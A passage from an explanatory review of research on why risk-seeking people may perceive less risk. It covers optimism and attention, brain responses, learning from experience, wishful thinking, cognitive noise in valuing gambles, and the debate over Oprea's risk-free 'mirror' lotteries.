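People who gamble readily may see less danger because they focus more on the prize, because uncertainty affects them less strongly, because their past risks turned out well, or because they believe what they would like to be true. These causes would produce similar correlations, but they differ in whether they imply a mistake about the odds. Someone who thinks mainly about the prize may still know the odds, while someone who has never seen the bad outcome may misjudge them.

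### Attention and memory

Suppose Ben thinks of the €15 when he looks at his ticket, while Anna thinks of going home with nothing. They may then name different prices even if both know that the chances are even. Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt (2023) examined this possibility in two experiments in Bonn.

The first study had 348 participants, nearly all of them students, who came for an hour a week for three weeks. Each week they answered the general risk question on the scale from 0 to 10. In the third week they also wrote down what they had been thinking of when they answered, and rated those thoughts from 1 (only the negative sides of risk) to 7 (only the positive sides). They also said how optimistic and how pessimistic they were in general. These two answers measure dispositional optimism, a stable tendency to expect things to turn out well for oneself. Scores from two different weeks correlated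 at 0.81.

Willingness to take risks had a correlation of 0.25 with optimism and 0.63 with the focus on good or bad sides. Together with sex and cognitive ability, this focus accounted for 41% of the variation in willingness, while thinking of large or small stakes accounted for only 3% with the same controls. Optimists tended to think of the good sides. Once Dohmen and colleagues controlled for this focus, optimism predicted willingness much less, and the difference between men and women became small and statistically insignificant.

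The 0.63 figure probably overstates the role of attention. Someone who has just rated their willingness at 8 may conclude that they were thinking of the good sides. Two research assistants independently judged the tone of the free texts, and their scores correlated at only 0.39 with the participants' own ratings. Tone still predicted willingness better than the size of the stakes did when the assistants' scores were used, so the link isn't just an effect of asking two similar questions in a row.

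Optimism also predicted choices with money at stake. The participants priced tickets that paid €15 with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, and the more optimistic ones required a smaller risk premium. In a representative German survey, optimists were 4.6 percentage points more likely than pessimists to live in a household that owned shares, and 2.5 points more likely to be self-employed.

The second experiment tested for a link between optimism and decision weights. Its 182 participants priced 25 gambles, and Dohmen and colleagues used those prices to estimate each person's weighting curve. More optimistic people tended to have a higher δ, meaning they gave the better outcome more weight.

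The same people then chose between a sure €13 and an even chance of €20 or €5. Grey boxes on the screen hid the gamble's two payoffs, and each payoff appeared only while the cursor was on its box. On average, people looked at the €20 payoff 3.4 times and the €5 payoff 2.5 times. Optimists looked more at the €20 relative to the €5, and people who did so were less likely to take the sure payment. The correlation between looking and choice was weak (r = −0.198), so looking accounts for about 4% of the variation in choices.

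Dohmen and colleagues tested memory with two short stories about a risky choice, one with a good ending and one with a bad ending. A week later, they asked participants which story came to mind first. Optimists were more likely to remember the one that ended well, although nothing in either story had happened to them.

Dohmen and colleagues conclude from these results that decision weights probably reflect attention more than misjudged probabilities. A person can dwell on the €20 while knowing that it comes up half the time. Attention and misjudgment both appear as a higher δ in rank-dependent utility, so the model can't separate them. But optimism is correlated with attention and memory as well as with δ, so attention is a plausible source of the higher δ.

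The data don't rule out misjudgment. Dohmen and colleagues did not compare people's decision weights with their own estimates of the chances, so an optimist with a high δ may also have felt that the ticket was more likely to win for them. The argument also links attention to δ only through optimism, and two things that each correlate weakly with optimism need not correlate with each other. Better evidence against misjudgment comes from Heger and Papageorge's jar experiment, where a chance to win $10 did not raise people's average estimate of odds they could see.

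It is also unclear whether looking at the €20 makes people gamble. Someone already inclined to gamble may check the prize again before deciding. An experiment that controlled how long people saw each payoff could test whether looking affects the choice.

### Brain responses to risk

Some neuroscientists have looked for differences between risk-seeking and risk-averse people before they make any choice. They usually define risk as the variance of the payoff. In *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues (2008) describe research that separates this variance from the expected payoff. A gamble's expected payoff rises steadily with the chance of winning, whereas its variance is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. In monkeys waiting for a possible drop of juice, at least a third of dopamine neurons showed a sustained signal that was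 strongest when the chance of juice was 50%.

For people, the researchers use a card game. A player bets €1 on whether the second of two cards, drawn from a deck numbered 1 to 10, will be higher or lower than the first. The odds are even when the player bets, but they change once the first card appears. The table shows the position of someone who has bet that the second card will be lower.

| First card | Chance of winning | Remaining risk (variance) | Risk prediction error |
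|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 89% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 78% | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 67% | 0.89 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 56% | 0.99 | −0.40 |

The risk prediction error measures how surprising the first card is. It is the square of the change in the expected payoff, minus the average square expected before the draw, which is 0.41. A 10 raises the expected payoff from €0 to €1, so the error is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. A 6 barely changes the expected payoff, so the error is negative.

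In *Neural Correlates of Anticipation Risk Reflect Risk Preferences* (2012), Rudorf, Preuschoff and Weber scanned people's brains while they played 90 rounds of this game, and analysed data from 56 of the players. A separate task measured each person's certainty equivalent for an even chance of winning 16 points, worth €8. By this measure, 11 people were risk-averse, 26 risk-neutral and 19 risk-seeking. The main analysis compared the risk seekers with everyone else.

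While players waited about six seconds for the second card, activity rose with the remaining risk in the ventral striatum, which is involved in processing rewards, and the anterior insula, which is involved in bodily feelings and the expectation of unpleasant events. When the remaining risk was high, both regions responded more strongly in the risk-averse and risk-neutral players than in the risk seekers. The difference remained when Rudorf and colleagues left out the risk-neutral players.

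The groups also differed when the first card appeared. Risk seekers responded more to positive than to negative risk prediction errors. Risk-averse players responded strongly, and almost equally, to both.

Risk-averse people register risk more strongly but tell surprises apart less well. These results are compatible because they concern different moments, and because a strong response isn't necessarily an accurate one. A sensitive smoke alarm, for example, detects every fire but also goes off for burnt toast. Rudorf and colleagues measured the strength of a response, not the accuracy of a judgment, so "perceiving risk more clearly" would be a misleading summary of the first result.

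Rudorf and colleagues suggest that the poor discrimination causes the strong response. On their account, people raise their estimate of risk after a positive error and lower it after a negative one. If risk-averse people don't lower it enough, their estimates will stay too high. Suppose that an activity turns out to have a risk of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so that the average is 1. A person who adjusts fully in both directions will settle near 1. A person whose downward adjustments are 20% too small will settle at the level R where the two adjustments balance:

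2 − R = 0.8R

This gives an R of about 1.11, an overestimate of 11%. The error grows in proportion to the risk, which fits the finding that the groups differed most in risky rounds. Rudorf and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds with the same 20% shortfall and got the same pattern. But they built the faulty adjustment into the simulation, so it can show only that the explanation is coherent.

The two findings may also be less independent than they seem. In the table, the error after the first card always equals 0.59 minus the remaining risk, apart from rounding, so the cards that produce negative errors are also the ones that leave the most risk. The analysis separates the two signals by timing, treating the first second after the card as surprise and the rest as anticipation. But the blood-flow response measured by a scanner takes several seconds to develop, so risk-averse players' strong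 response to negative errors could be the start of their response to a risky wait.

In the simulation, risk seekers estimate risk correctly and risk-averse people overestimate it. If the explanation is right, risk seekers see less risk than other people without underestimating it.

The experiment didn't measure anyone's estimate of the risk, so it provides no direct evidence of overestimation. The players made no decision during the wait, so their brain responses can't come from weighing up a choice. But people who dislike uncertainty may feel tense while they wait, even if they judge the odds accurately. A stronger response in the insula could reflect that dislike.

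*The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2025) makes this reading more plausible. Kim and colleagues scanned 41 people who saw symbols that predicted drops of pleasant, unpleasant or neutral liquid with a probability of 0%, 50% or 100%. The participants rated how pleasant each symbol and each outcome was. Kim and colleagues calculated an objective error from the actual probabilities and a subjective error from the gap between the two ratings. Both errors measure only the size of a surprise, whereas Rudorf and colleagues' measure also has a sign. Activity in the anterior insula tracked the subjective error more closely, while activity in the mid-insula, further back, tracked the objective one.

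Rudorf and colleagues found differences between risk-seeking and risk-averse people in the anterior insula, among other regions. If the anterior insula mainly tracks how good or bad events feel compared with what a person expected, a stronger response there is weak evidence that the person has overestimated a gamble's variance. But Kim and colleagues did not compare these two groups, and their results with drops of liquid may not apply to money.

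Research on novelty seeking, a personality trait marked by excitement about new things, leaves the same ambiguity. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Novelty seeking is related to individual risk preference and brain activation*, studied 30 students in Hefei, only three of them women, who made 180 choices among four decks of cards. Students higher in novelty seeking took more risk (r = 0.555) and showed weaker responses to risk in four brain regions, including parts of the insula and striatum (r between −0.51 and −0.57). When Wang and colleagues held risk preference constant, only the response in the right posterior insula was still significantly related to novelty seeking. They point out that a bold person may either prefer risk or ignore it. They lean towards lower sensitivity or lower aversion to risk, but both preferring risk and ignoring it remain possible on their data.

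Correlations from 30 people are also imprecise. The true value behind the 0.555 could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 0.76. With this sample size and the strict threshold that Wang and colleagues applied to the brain regions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to count as significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, a sample would pass the test only if its correlation were more than twice the true value.

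Broader evidence suggests that such exaggeration is a concern. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, which draws on part of the Basel and Berlin sample, correlated brain responses in two tasks with several measures of risk preference. The correlations ranged from −0.21 to 0.23 and averaged almost exactly zero. The strongest ones involved financial risk-taking and impulsivity, and their direction differed between the balloon task and the monetary gambles. Rudorf and colleagues' own data also give reason for caution. The groups differed in risky rounds, but people's certainty equivalents did not correlate with how strongly their brains responded to rising risk.

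### Learning from one's own results

Most people learn the dangers of driving or climbing from experience rather than from a table of probabilities, and in experiments, learning this way changes how much a rare outcome influences people's choices. Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010), in *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities*, review studies in which people click on two boxes to sample their payoffs as often as they like, then make one choice for money. In one problem from Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), the first box pays 4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, and the second always pays 3. Of the people who read these probabilities, 36% chose the first box, compared with 88% of those who learned by sampling.

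People who read a description of a gamble tend to give a rare outcome more weight than its probability, while people who learn by sampling the gamble's outcomes tend to give it less. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig describe it as a systematic finding of more than a decade of research.

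Small samples explain much of the gap. People typically drew about seven times from each box. In seven draws, a 20% outcome appears 1.4 times on average, but 58% of people will see it at most once. A 5% outcome won't appear at all for 70% of them. The observed frequency is still correct when averaged over everyone, because those who do see the rare outcome see it in more than 5% of their draws. But most people will have an overly favourable impression of a gamble with a rare bad outcome.

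Larger samples narrow the gap between the two groups' choices but do not close it. In the 2004 experiment, people made about 15 draws in total, and the groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the problems. In a later experiment, everyone made 100 draws and estimated the probabilities very accurately, but a gap of 15 points remained. Hau and colleagues found that forgetting earlier draws plays only a small role. So experience can lower the weight people give a rare outcome even when their beliefs about its probability are correct.

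It can also make people who overestimate the danger look bold. In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019), people chose 120 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20 points, which have the same expected loss. After each choice, they saw the results of both options, and from the 41st round on they also estimated the chance of the large loss before choosing. They took the gamble more than half the time, as if they underweighted the loss, but their average estimates were above 15%. In the experiment by Barron and Yechiam (2009) that inspired this one, the average estimate was about 25%, which would give the gamble an expected loss of 5 points.

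Szollosi and colleagues attribute this to people believing they could predict when the loss would come. After a loss, most participants thought another was unlikely for a few rounds and then increasingly likely. Someone who thinks the loss comes in a quarter of the rounds, and thinks they know which ones, will gamble in the other three-quarters, so their seemingly reckless choices are consistent with their seemingly pessimistic estimates. Of the participants, 83% gambled less when they thought a loss was more likely. About 77% showed signs of looking for patterns, and the rest gave estimates that did not depend on how recently the loss had occurred.

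All this makes people in general bolder about rare dangers. To explain why people differ, we need differences in their experiences, which can arise by chance. Suppose 100 people with the same attitude to risk choose every day between a sure €6 and a ticket that pays €15 half the time, without knowing the odds. When they all try the ticket once, about 50 get nothing, conclude that it is worthless and take the €6 from then on. If the other 50 keep choosing the ticket, they will learn that it pays €7.50 on average. An observer would then find a cautious group with a low opinion of the gamble and a bold group with a higher one.

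People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stop choosing it and never find out. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. They show that such learning biases people against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they have no dislike of risk.

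They also find that people take more risks if they learn slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully, because one bad result is less likely to put them off. A slow learner will give a good gamble another chance but also stay longer with a bad one. Differences in how fast people react to bad results could therefore look like differences in risk attitude.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose an option less often after a disappointment but don't quit altogether. Someone who cuts back from ten rafting trips a year to one still gets new information, but corrects a false impression far more slowly. The paper's 2024 version shows that most learners who follow the rules of probability perfectly will also underestimate such an option.

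When the bad outcome is rare, small samples encourage boldness and the hot stove effect encourages caution. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) tested which effect is stronger, using 42 students in Kyoto. In each of 400 rounds, the students clicked one of two unlabelled buttons and saw only that button's payoff. One button had an 80% chance of giving 4 points and otherwise gave nothing, and the other always gave 3. In earlier experiments by Barron and Erev, people chose the riskier button 63% of the time. Fujikawa's students chose it 48% of the time, and he concludes that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

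Students varied widely around the average. Five chose the riskier button in more than 90% of the rounds, while seven chose it in fewer than 2%. Three of those seven clicked it only once and two never did, which is too few tries to learn that it paid more on average. Some of the seven may have given up after a zero, as the hot stove effect predicts, but the two who never tried the button must have had another reason.

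Outside the laboratory, experience could link boldness and perception by leading both cautious and bold people to misjudge risk. For example, people who have an early accident while climbing may give it up and continue to overestimate its dangers. Those who climb for years without an accident may come to underestimate the dangers, because even a long run of trips may not include a rare accident. A survey of active climbers would then find people who take more risk and see less of it, partly because many of those who had bad experiences have quit.

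### Wishful thinking

People may also see less danger because the thought of it is unpleasant. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested this in five experiments with 1,714 participants. People identified visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were less likely to identify these patterns correctly than the others.

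The bias was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Paying people for accuracy reduced it only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. When the patterns could lead to a monetary gain instead, Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking, which suggests that people were trying to avoid anxiety more than to enjoy a pleasant prospect.

These conditions help explain why wishful thinking is hard to find in lottery experiments. Heger and Papageorge's jars involved a possible gain, and the participants knew what was in them, so they faced no threat and little ambiguity. A climber deciding whether a dark cloud means a storm faces both a threat and ambiguity.

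Wishful thinking could weaken or strengthen the link between boldness and low perceived risk. If people play down threats to relieve anxiety, those who worry most have the most reason to do it, and many of them may be cautious, which could weaken the link. Wishful thinking would strengthen the link if some people are better at reassuring themselves and become bold as a result, or if people start to worry only after they have committed to a risk. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to measure each person's risk attitude separately and compare it with how strongly threats distort what that person sees.

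### Which way does the influence run?

Experiments that change one factor and observe another provide the best evidence of the direction of causation. Engelmann and colleagues varied the consequences of a pattern, and people's perceptions changed. In the studies that Hau and colleagues review, people who read the probabilities chose differently from people who sampled the outcomes. Szollosi and colleagues paid some participants for accurate estimates as well as for their choices. These participants' estimates of the loss fell towards the true 15%, and in the third experiment they also gambled significantly more often. The work on attention and brain responses mostly relies on correlations between people.

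| Line of evidence | Direction it supports | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and memory | Optimism directs attention to good outcomes, which encourages risk-taking | People look at the prize because they already want to gamble |
| Brain responses | No clear direction | Dislike of risk produces the stronger response |
| Experience | Past results shape beliefs and weights, which shape choices, which limit what people learn next | An existing risk attitude determines who tries the gamble in the first place |
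| Wishful thinking | The wish to avoid a bad outcome changes what people see | None for the average effect, but its link to risk type is unknown |

A cause of the correlation has to affect some people more than others, as early luck does in the ticket example. If experience made Anna and Ben more optimistic about rare accidents by the same amount, Ben would still be just as much bolder than Anna, so an effect on the average person can't explain why they differ. Dohmen and colleagues and Rudorf and colleagues did compare different people, but they never altered anyone's attention or brain response to see whether risk-taking would change as a result.

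## Is a risk attitude partly a misreading of the gamble?

People may also misread the gamble itself, because they have only a rough sense of the size of its payoffs or their probability. An apparent taste for or against risk could then be a side effect of this imprecision. Economists became interested in this idea partly because the traditional explanation, a curved utility of money, fails badly for small bets.

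### Why small bets are a puzzle

Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 no matter how wealthy they were. If utility depends on total wealth, gaining $110 must add no more utility than losing $100 would remove. Each dollar gained is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. This holds at every level of wealth, so if extra dollars never become more valuable as wealth grows, each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the $110 before it. Even an infinite series of such gains adds at most 11 times as much utility as the first $110.

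Losses become more painful at a similar rate. Each $110 lost is worth at least 1.1 times as much utility as the $110 above it, so losing $880 lowers utility by at least 12.6 times as much as gaining the first $110 raises it. The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $880 or winning any amount, even a billion dollars.

The economist Matthew Rabin published this calibration argument in 2000. Many people turn down the small bet, but hardly anyone would turn down the large one, so the curvature of utility over wealth can't explain their caution. Anna's utility curve avoids the problem only because it applies to the prize alone. If her exponent of 0.8 applied to a total wealth of €20,000, she would price the €15 ticket at about €7.4997 instead of €6.31.

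A common response is that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, as in prospect theory. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, object that this doesn't explain why people would judge money in a way that seems to work against their own interests. They propose that people want to maximise expected wealth but have to rely on an imprecise mental picture of the options.

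### A noisy sense of size

The proposal comes from research on perception. When people estimate the number of dots in a cloud without counting, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. They also tend to overestimate small numbers of dots and underestimate large ones. Khaw and colleagues argue that written numbers evoke the same rough sense of size, so someone can repeat "€15" perfectly and still choose based on a vague impression of how much it is.

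Their model covers a choice between a sure sum C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. The person registers each payoff as a signal on a logarithmic scale:

signal = log(payoff) + random error

The errors have a standard deviation of ν on a logarithmic scale, where an error of a given size is the same percentage of any payoff. A ν of 0.07 therefore means a typical error of about 7%, whether the payoff is 10 cents or $10.

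Next, the person combines the signal with a prior, meaning what they expect payoffs to be before seeing this one. If the logarithms of the expected payoffs have a standard deviation of σ, the best estimate gives the signal a weight of

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

and gives the rest to the average expected payoff. With no noise, β is 1 and the person takes the signal at face value. As noise increases, β falls, and the person pulls every estimate closer to an ordinary payoff. This makes unusually large payoffs look smaller and unusually small ones look larger.

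The person then takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X is greater than the estimate of C. This rule maximises expected money, given the noisy signals, and involves no dislike of risk. But pulling both estimates towards the same average shrinks the typical ratio between them from X/C to (X/C)^β. Since the prize is larger than the sure sum, the gamble tends to look worse than it is. The chance of accepting it is

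Φ([log(X/C) − (1/β) × log(1/p)] / (√2 × ν))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person accepts half the time when X/C equals (1/p)^(1/β). With any noise at all, this is more than 1/p, the ratio at which the gamble is fair.

As an example, Khaw and colleagues use a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, in which people repeatedly decided whether to pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize. A σ of 0.26 and a ν of 0.07 fit one participant's choices well. These values give a β of about 0.93 and the following chances of accepting:

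| Prize | Expected value | Predicted chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cents | 4.5 cents | 6% |
| 10 cents | 5 cents | 31% |
| 11 cents | 5.5 cents | 68% |
| 12 cents | 6 cents | 91% |

The model predicts that this person will be indifferent at a prize of about 10.5 cents, close to the actual figure of about 10.7 cents. A researcher would call this person risk-averse, although in the model the person cares only about the average payoff.

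The model also avoids Rabin's problem. The prize has to be about 5% larger than a fair one whatever the stakes, so caution over a few cents doesn't imply absurd caution over thousands of dollars. The same noise can make a person look risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses. A possible loss of 10 cents seems less than twice as large as a sure loss of 5 cents, so 69% of the time the person would choose an even chance of losing 10 cents over the sure loss.

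### Testing the model

If the model is right, only the ratio of the prize to the sure sum should matter. To test this, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure sum and a fixed 58% chance of winning a prize. The sure sums ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prizes were one to four times as large. The researchers chose awkward numbers to discourage exact arithmetic, and repeated every choice in random order to see how often people changed their minds.

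When Khaw and colleagues plotted the share of gambles accepted against the ratio, the curves for the six sure sums nearly coincided, and only the one for $31.40 was clearly flatter. After allowing for the extra flexibility of separate curves, the evidence favoured a single curve over six for 19 of the 20 students. The model also fitted better than standard models that combine a curved utility for the prize with random errors in valuing each option.

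However, the good fit doesn't prove that perception is the cause. Someone with a genuine utility curve of x^β, whose valuations contain percentage errors of the right size, would make the same choices. The result also may not extend to larger stakes. Holt and Laury found that people became more risk-averse when real payoffs rose to hundreds of dollars, and Khaw and colleagues accept that the declining marginal utility of wealth could add to risk aversion at those stakes.

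### Do noisier people avoid more risk?

The model predicts that people with noisier perception, and therefore a lower β, will be both less consistent and more risk-averse for gains. This prediction could help separate perception from taste. Anna's price of €6.31 corresponds to a β of 0.8, so her ν is half her σ. If she could perceive the payoffs exactly, she would ask €7.50.

Khaw and colleagues found that students whose choices were more random also tended to be more risk-averse. This link alone is weak evidence that risk aversion is partly a misreading of the gamble, because careless answers can produce it too. In their experiment, a risk-neutral person would take the gamble at five of the nine ratios. Someone answering at random would take it half the time, and so would look slightly risk-averse.

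Khaw and colleagues cite other experiments that provide better evidence. Garcia and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and separately measured how precisely people represent numbers. People with less precise representations chose more randomly and were more risk-averse. Gerhardt and colleagues (2016) found that people became more risk-averse when they had to do another mental task at the same time, which suggests that imprecision causes some of the aversion. Frydman and Jin (2019) made people's choices less random by narrowing the range of payoffs.

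Broader evidence on individual differences is less favourable to the model. If people with greater cognitive ability perceive numbers with less noise, they should be less risk-averse in lottery tasks. But Olschewski and colleagues found that the correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion in these tasks was about zero on average and varied from task to task. This doesn't refute the model, because general ability is only a rough measure of numerical precision, but it suggests that the link between noise and risk aversion depends on the task.

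The way researchers measure risk attitude can also exaggerate or hide the link. In *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, Belzil and Jagelka (2025) estimate that, in a complex but commonly used task, the median person's measured risk aversion is biased by 50% if researchers ignore errors from inattention.

### Noise about unlikely events

Khaw and colleagues' basic model assumes that people know the probability exactly. *Endogenous Risk Attitudes* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation of why people might give unlikely events too much weight. In its model, a person judges a lottery by taking many noisy measurements of its possible rewards, and must choose how many to take for each outcome. The best strategy oversamples unlikely outcomes, giving them a share of the measurements larger than their probability.

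For example, a person might devote 10% of their measurements to an outcome with a 5% chance. Someone who fully understands the lottery can correct for this, and their choices become undistorted as the noise shrinks. But someone who underrates the lottery's complexity and simply averages the measurements in effect gives the outcome a weight of 10%. Oversampling therefore helps explain the fourfold pattern, but it doesn't make anyone more risk-seeking in general.

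### Valuing lotteries that contain no risk

If people misread gambles because gambles are hard to evaluate, they should make similar errors when valuing riskless payments that are just as hard to evaluate. Oprea tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contain $25 each and 10 contain nothing. As a lottery, the set pays whatever is in one randomly opened box. As a "mirror", it pays the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A person may reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

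In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, and showed the fourfold pattern in both. For example, they overvalued a mirror with 10 boxes of $25 and undervalued one with 90. On average, the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, was about 80% as strong in the mirrors.

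Oprea also found that people whose lottery prices were further from expected value made larger errors with the mirrors (r = 0.68). The correlation was 0.62 when only errors in the direction of the fourfold pattern or loss aversion counted as positive. Only 14% of people showed these patterns for lotteries but not for mirrors, whereas everyone should if the patterns reflect attitudes to risk. Changing how people stated their values had about four times the effect of removing the risk.

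Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. A person who finds the calculation hard may use a shortcut, which produces the same errors whether or not there is any risk.

### Were the participants confused?

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), by Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu, disputes this conclusion. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median person valued the mirrors at exactly their expected value and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

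Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of the participants gave incoherent prices, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. Even among those who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% did so. In earlier experiments, about 3% did.

Confusion could create the fourfold pattern by itself. Suppose people can name any price from $0 to $25, and those who don't understand the question answer at random. Their answers will average $12.50 for every set of boxes. If one person in five does this and the rest give the correct value, the average price will be $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. Confused people would make these errors on both lotteries and mirrors, which would make the prices for the two correlated.

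Oprea (2025) answers in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who got feedback on wrong answers and made fewer errors as they went on. Among participants who made no errors on these questions, average prices for the mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern, and lottery and mirror errors were still strongly correlated. About 75% of the departures from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

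In a reply to Data Colada, Oprea also denies having rejected prospect theory. The theory has always described how people behave, and the dispute is about why they behave that way.

Both medians and averages can mislead here. The median can equal the correct value even if a large minority makes systematic errors, and a few people answering at random can be enough to create a systematic pattern in the average. Some people who passed the comprehension questions still gave incoherent prices, so the average among those who passed doesn't rule out confusion.

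Direct choices between two options are less prone to this problem. Random answers pull the results towards an even split, so they can't create a preference for long shots. According to Data Colada, Wu used such choices and found that people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently.

### The "Improvability" experiments

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question with direct choices and checked how people understood each one. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. In a risky choice, one bag paid a sure sum and the other gave a 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's expected value in half of these choices and $1 below it in the other half, so a risk-neutral person would choose the sure sum half the time.

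The risk-free version replaced the gamble with its expected value, written as a formula. For example, a bag with an even chance of paying $30 became one in which every ticket paid 0.5 × $30. Since both bags now paid a fixed amount, one choice was always correct. People also filled in tables showing the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid, some before each choice and others after all their choices.

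Bernheim and colleagues later ran another experiment with 1,200 people, using the same display for both versions, as Oprea had. Half of the people received reminders that the risk-free choices involved no risk. The table combines the results. The percentages in the first two columns would be 50% if people always chose the more valuable option.

| Group | Chose the sure sum over the gamble | Chose the sure sum over the formula or mirror | Wrong answers in all risk-free choices |
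|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Same display, no reminders | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Same display, with reminders | 76% | 53% | 27% |
| Same display, no quiz errors | 81% | 49% | 8% |

(The last row includes people with and without reminders. The results with the same display come from the first block of choices, before people had seen the other version.)

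People avoided the gambles about equally in every group. In the risk-free version, their preference for the sure sum shrank when the design drew attention to the absence of risk, and it disappeared among people who had understood the instructions. The common-ratio effect, in which people become more willing to choose the riskier option when the chances of winning each prize shrink by the same factor, was also much weaker in the risk-free version when people filled in the tables first.

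The tables suggest that many of the people who seemed risk-averse in the risk-free tasks had mistaken them for gambles, so their preference for the sure sum could reflect an ordinary dislike of risk. In 12% of these tasks, people described at least one bag as if its payoff were uncertain. They chose the sure sum 71% of the time in these cases, compared with 53% in the others.

These experiments weaken the case for treating risk aversion as a calculation error, but they don't settle the dispute, because Bernheim and colleagues studied caution over small gains and the common-ratio effect, whereas Oprea studied the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. Some people also chose wrongly after filling in the table correctly, and they made about a quarter of the wrong choices in the risk-free tasks where the tables came first.

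The experiments also don't rule out Khaw and colleagues' model, in which people can know the numbers and still judge them imprecisely. In another of Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, 82% of people said they had used calculations for the risk-free choices, compared with 48% for the risky ones. People who calculate an exact answer don't need a rough sense of how large the numbers are, so imprecise judgment could affect the risky choices without affecting the risk-free ones.

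### Who is misreading the gamble?

In Khaw and colleagues' model, risk attitudes come partly from misperception, but for gains it is the cautious person who sees the gamble less accurately. Removing the noise would raise Anna's price to the expected value. Ben's price of €9 would require a β of about 1.36, but β can never exceed 1. A version of the model in which people have different expectations for prizes and sure sums could still produce his price. For instance, if Ben was used to much larger prizes, he might overestimate the €15. But that requires an extra assumption about him, because noise alone doesn't make anyone risk-seeking for gains.

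Errors that pull prices towards the middle don't consistently make people look either risk-seeking or risk-averse. The same confused people would look risk-seeking in an experiment with many long shots and risk-averse in one with many near-certainties.

Among people who filled in Bernheim and colleagues' tables before choosing, those who made an error in describing a gamble chose the sure sum 67% of the time, compared with 75% for those who described it accurately. People who made errors thus gambled somewhat more often, which fits the claim about risk seekers. But random answers would also lower the share choosing the sure sum, by moving it towards 50%, and the tables don't show whether people had underestimated the chance of getting nothing.

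When people were less than fully confident in a risky choice, they more often attributed this to the uncertain outcome than to doubts about their decision. In the group that filled in the tables afterwards, people chose the sure sum only 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50 out of 100, compared with 78% otherwise. Those who took the gamble might have suspected that they were making a mistake, so Bernheim and colleagues asked a new group why they were less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option's outcome was uncertain. For only 22%, a top-rated reason implied doubt about the quality of the decision, such as not understanding the options.

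The wording of the question made some difference. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, define cognitive uncertainty as doubt about which decision is best before the outcome is known, given the person's preferences. When Bernheim and colleagues asked a question designed to measure this, the share of choices with a top-rated reason implying such doubt rose to 38%. Uncertainty about the outcome was still a common reason, so low confidence in a bold choice often means only that the person knows the gamble may fail.

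Oprea's correlations show that people with a stronger fourfold pattern in lotteries also tend to have one in mirrors. But someone with a strong fourfold pattern is bold about some gambles and cautious about others, so these correlations also don't identify risk seekers as the people in error. To test the claim about risk types, researchers would need to measure boldness across a balanced set of gambles, measure numerical precision in a separate task, and check whether the boldest people misjudge payoffs or chances in the direction that favours gambling.

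## Do risk seekers accept more risk than they intend?

Suppose Clara and David are each offered an even-money bet of €100, which they win or lose with equal chance. The bet's expected value is zero, and both of them value money in proportion to its amount. Clara believes that the chance of losing is only 0.435. David knows that it is 0.5, but he gives winning a decision weight of 0.565. For both of them, the bet is worth

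0.565 × €100 − 0.435 × €100 = €13

so each would pay up to €13 to play. If a bookmaker charges €10, both will play, and both will lose €10 on average.

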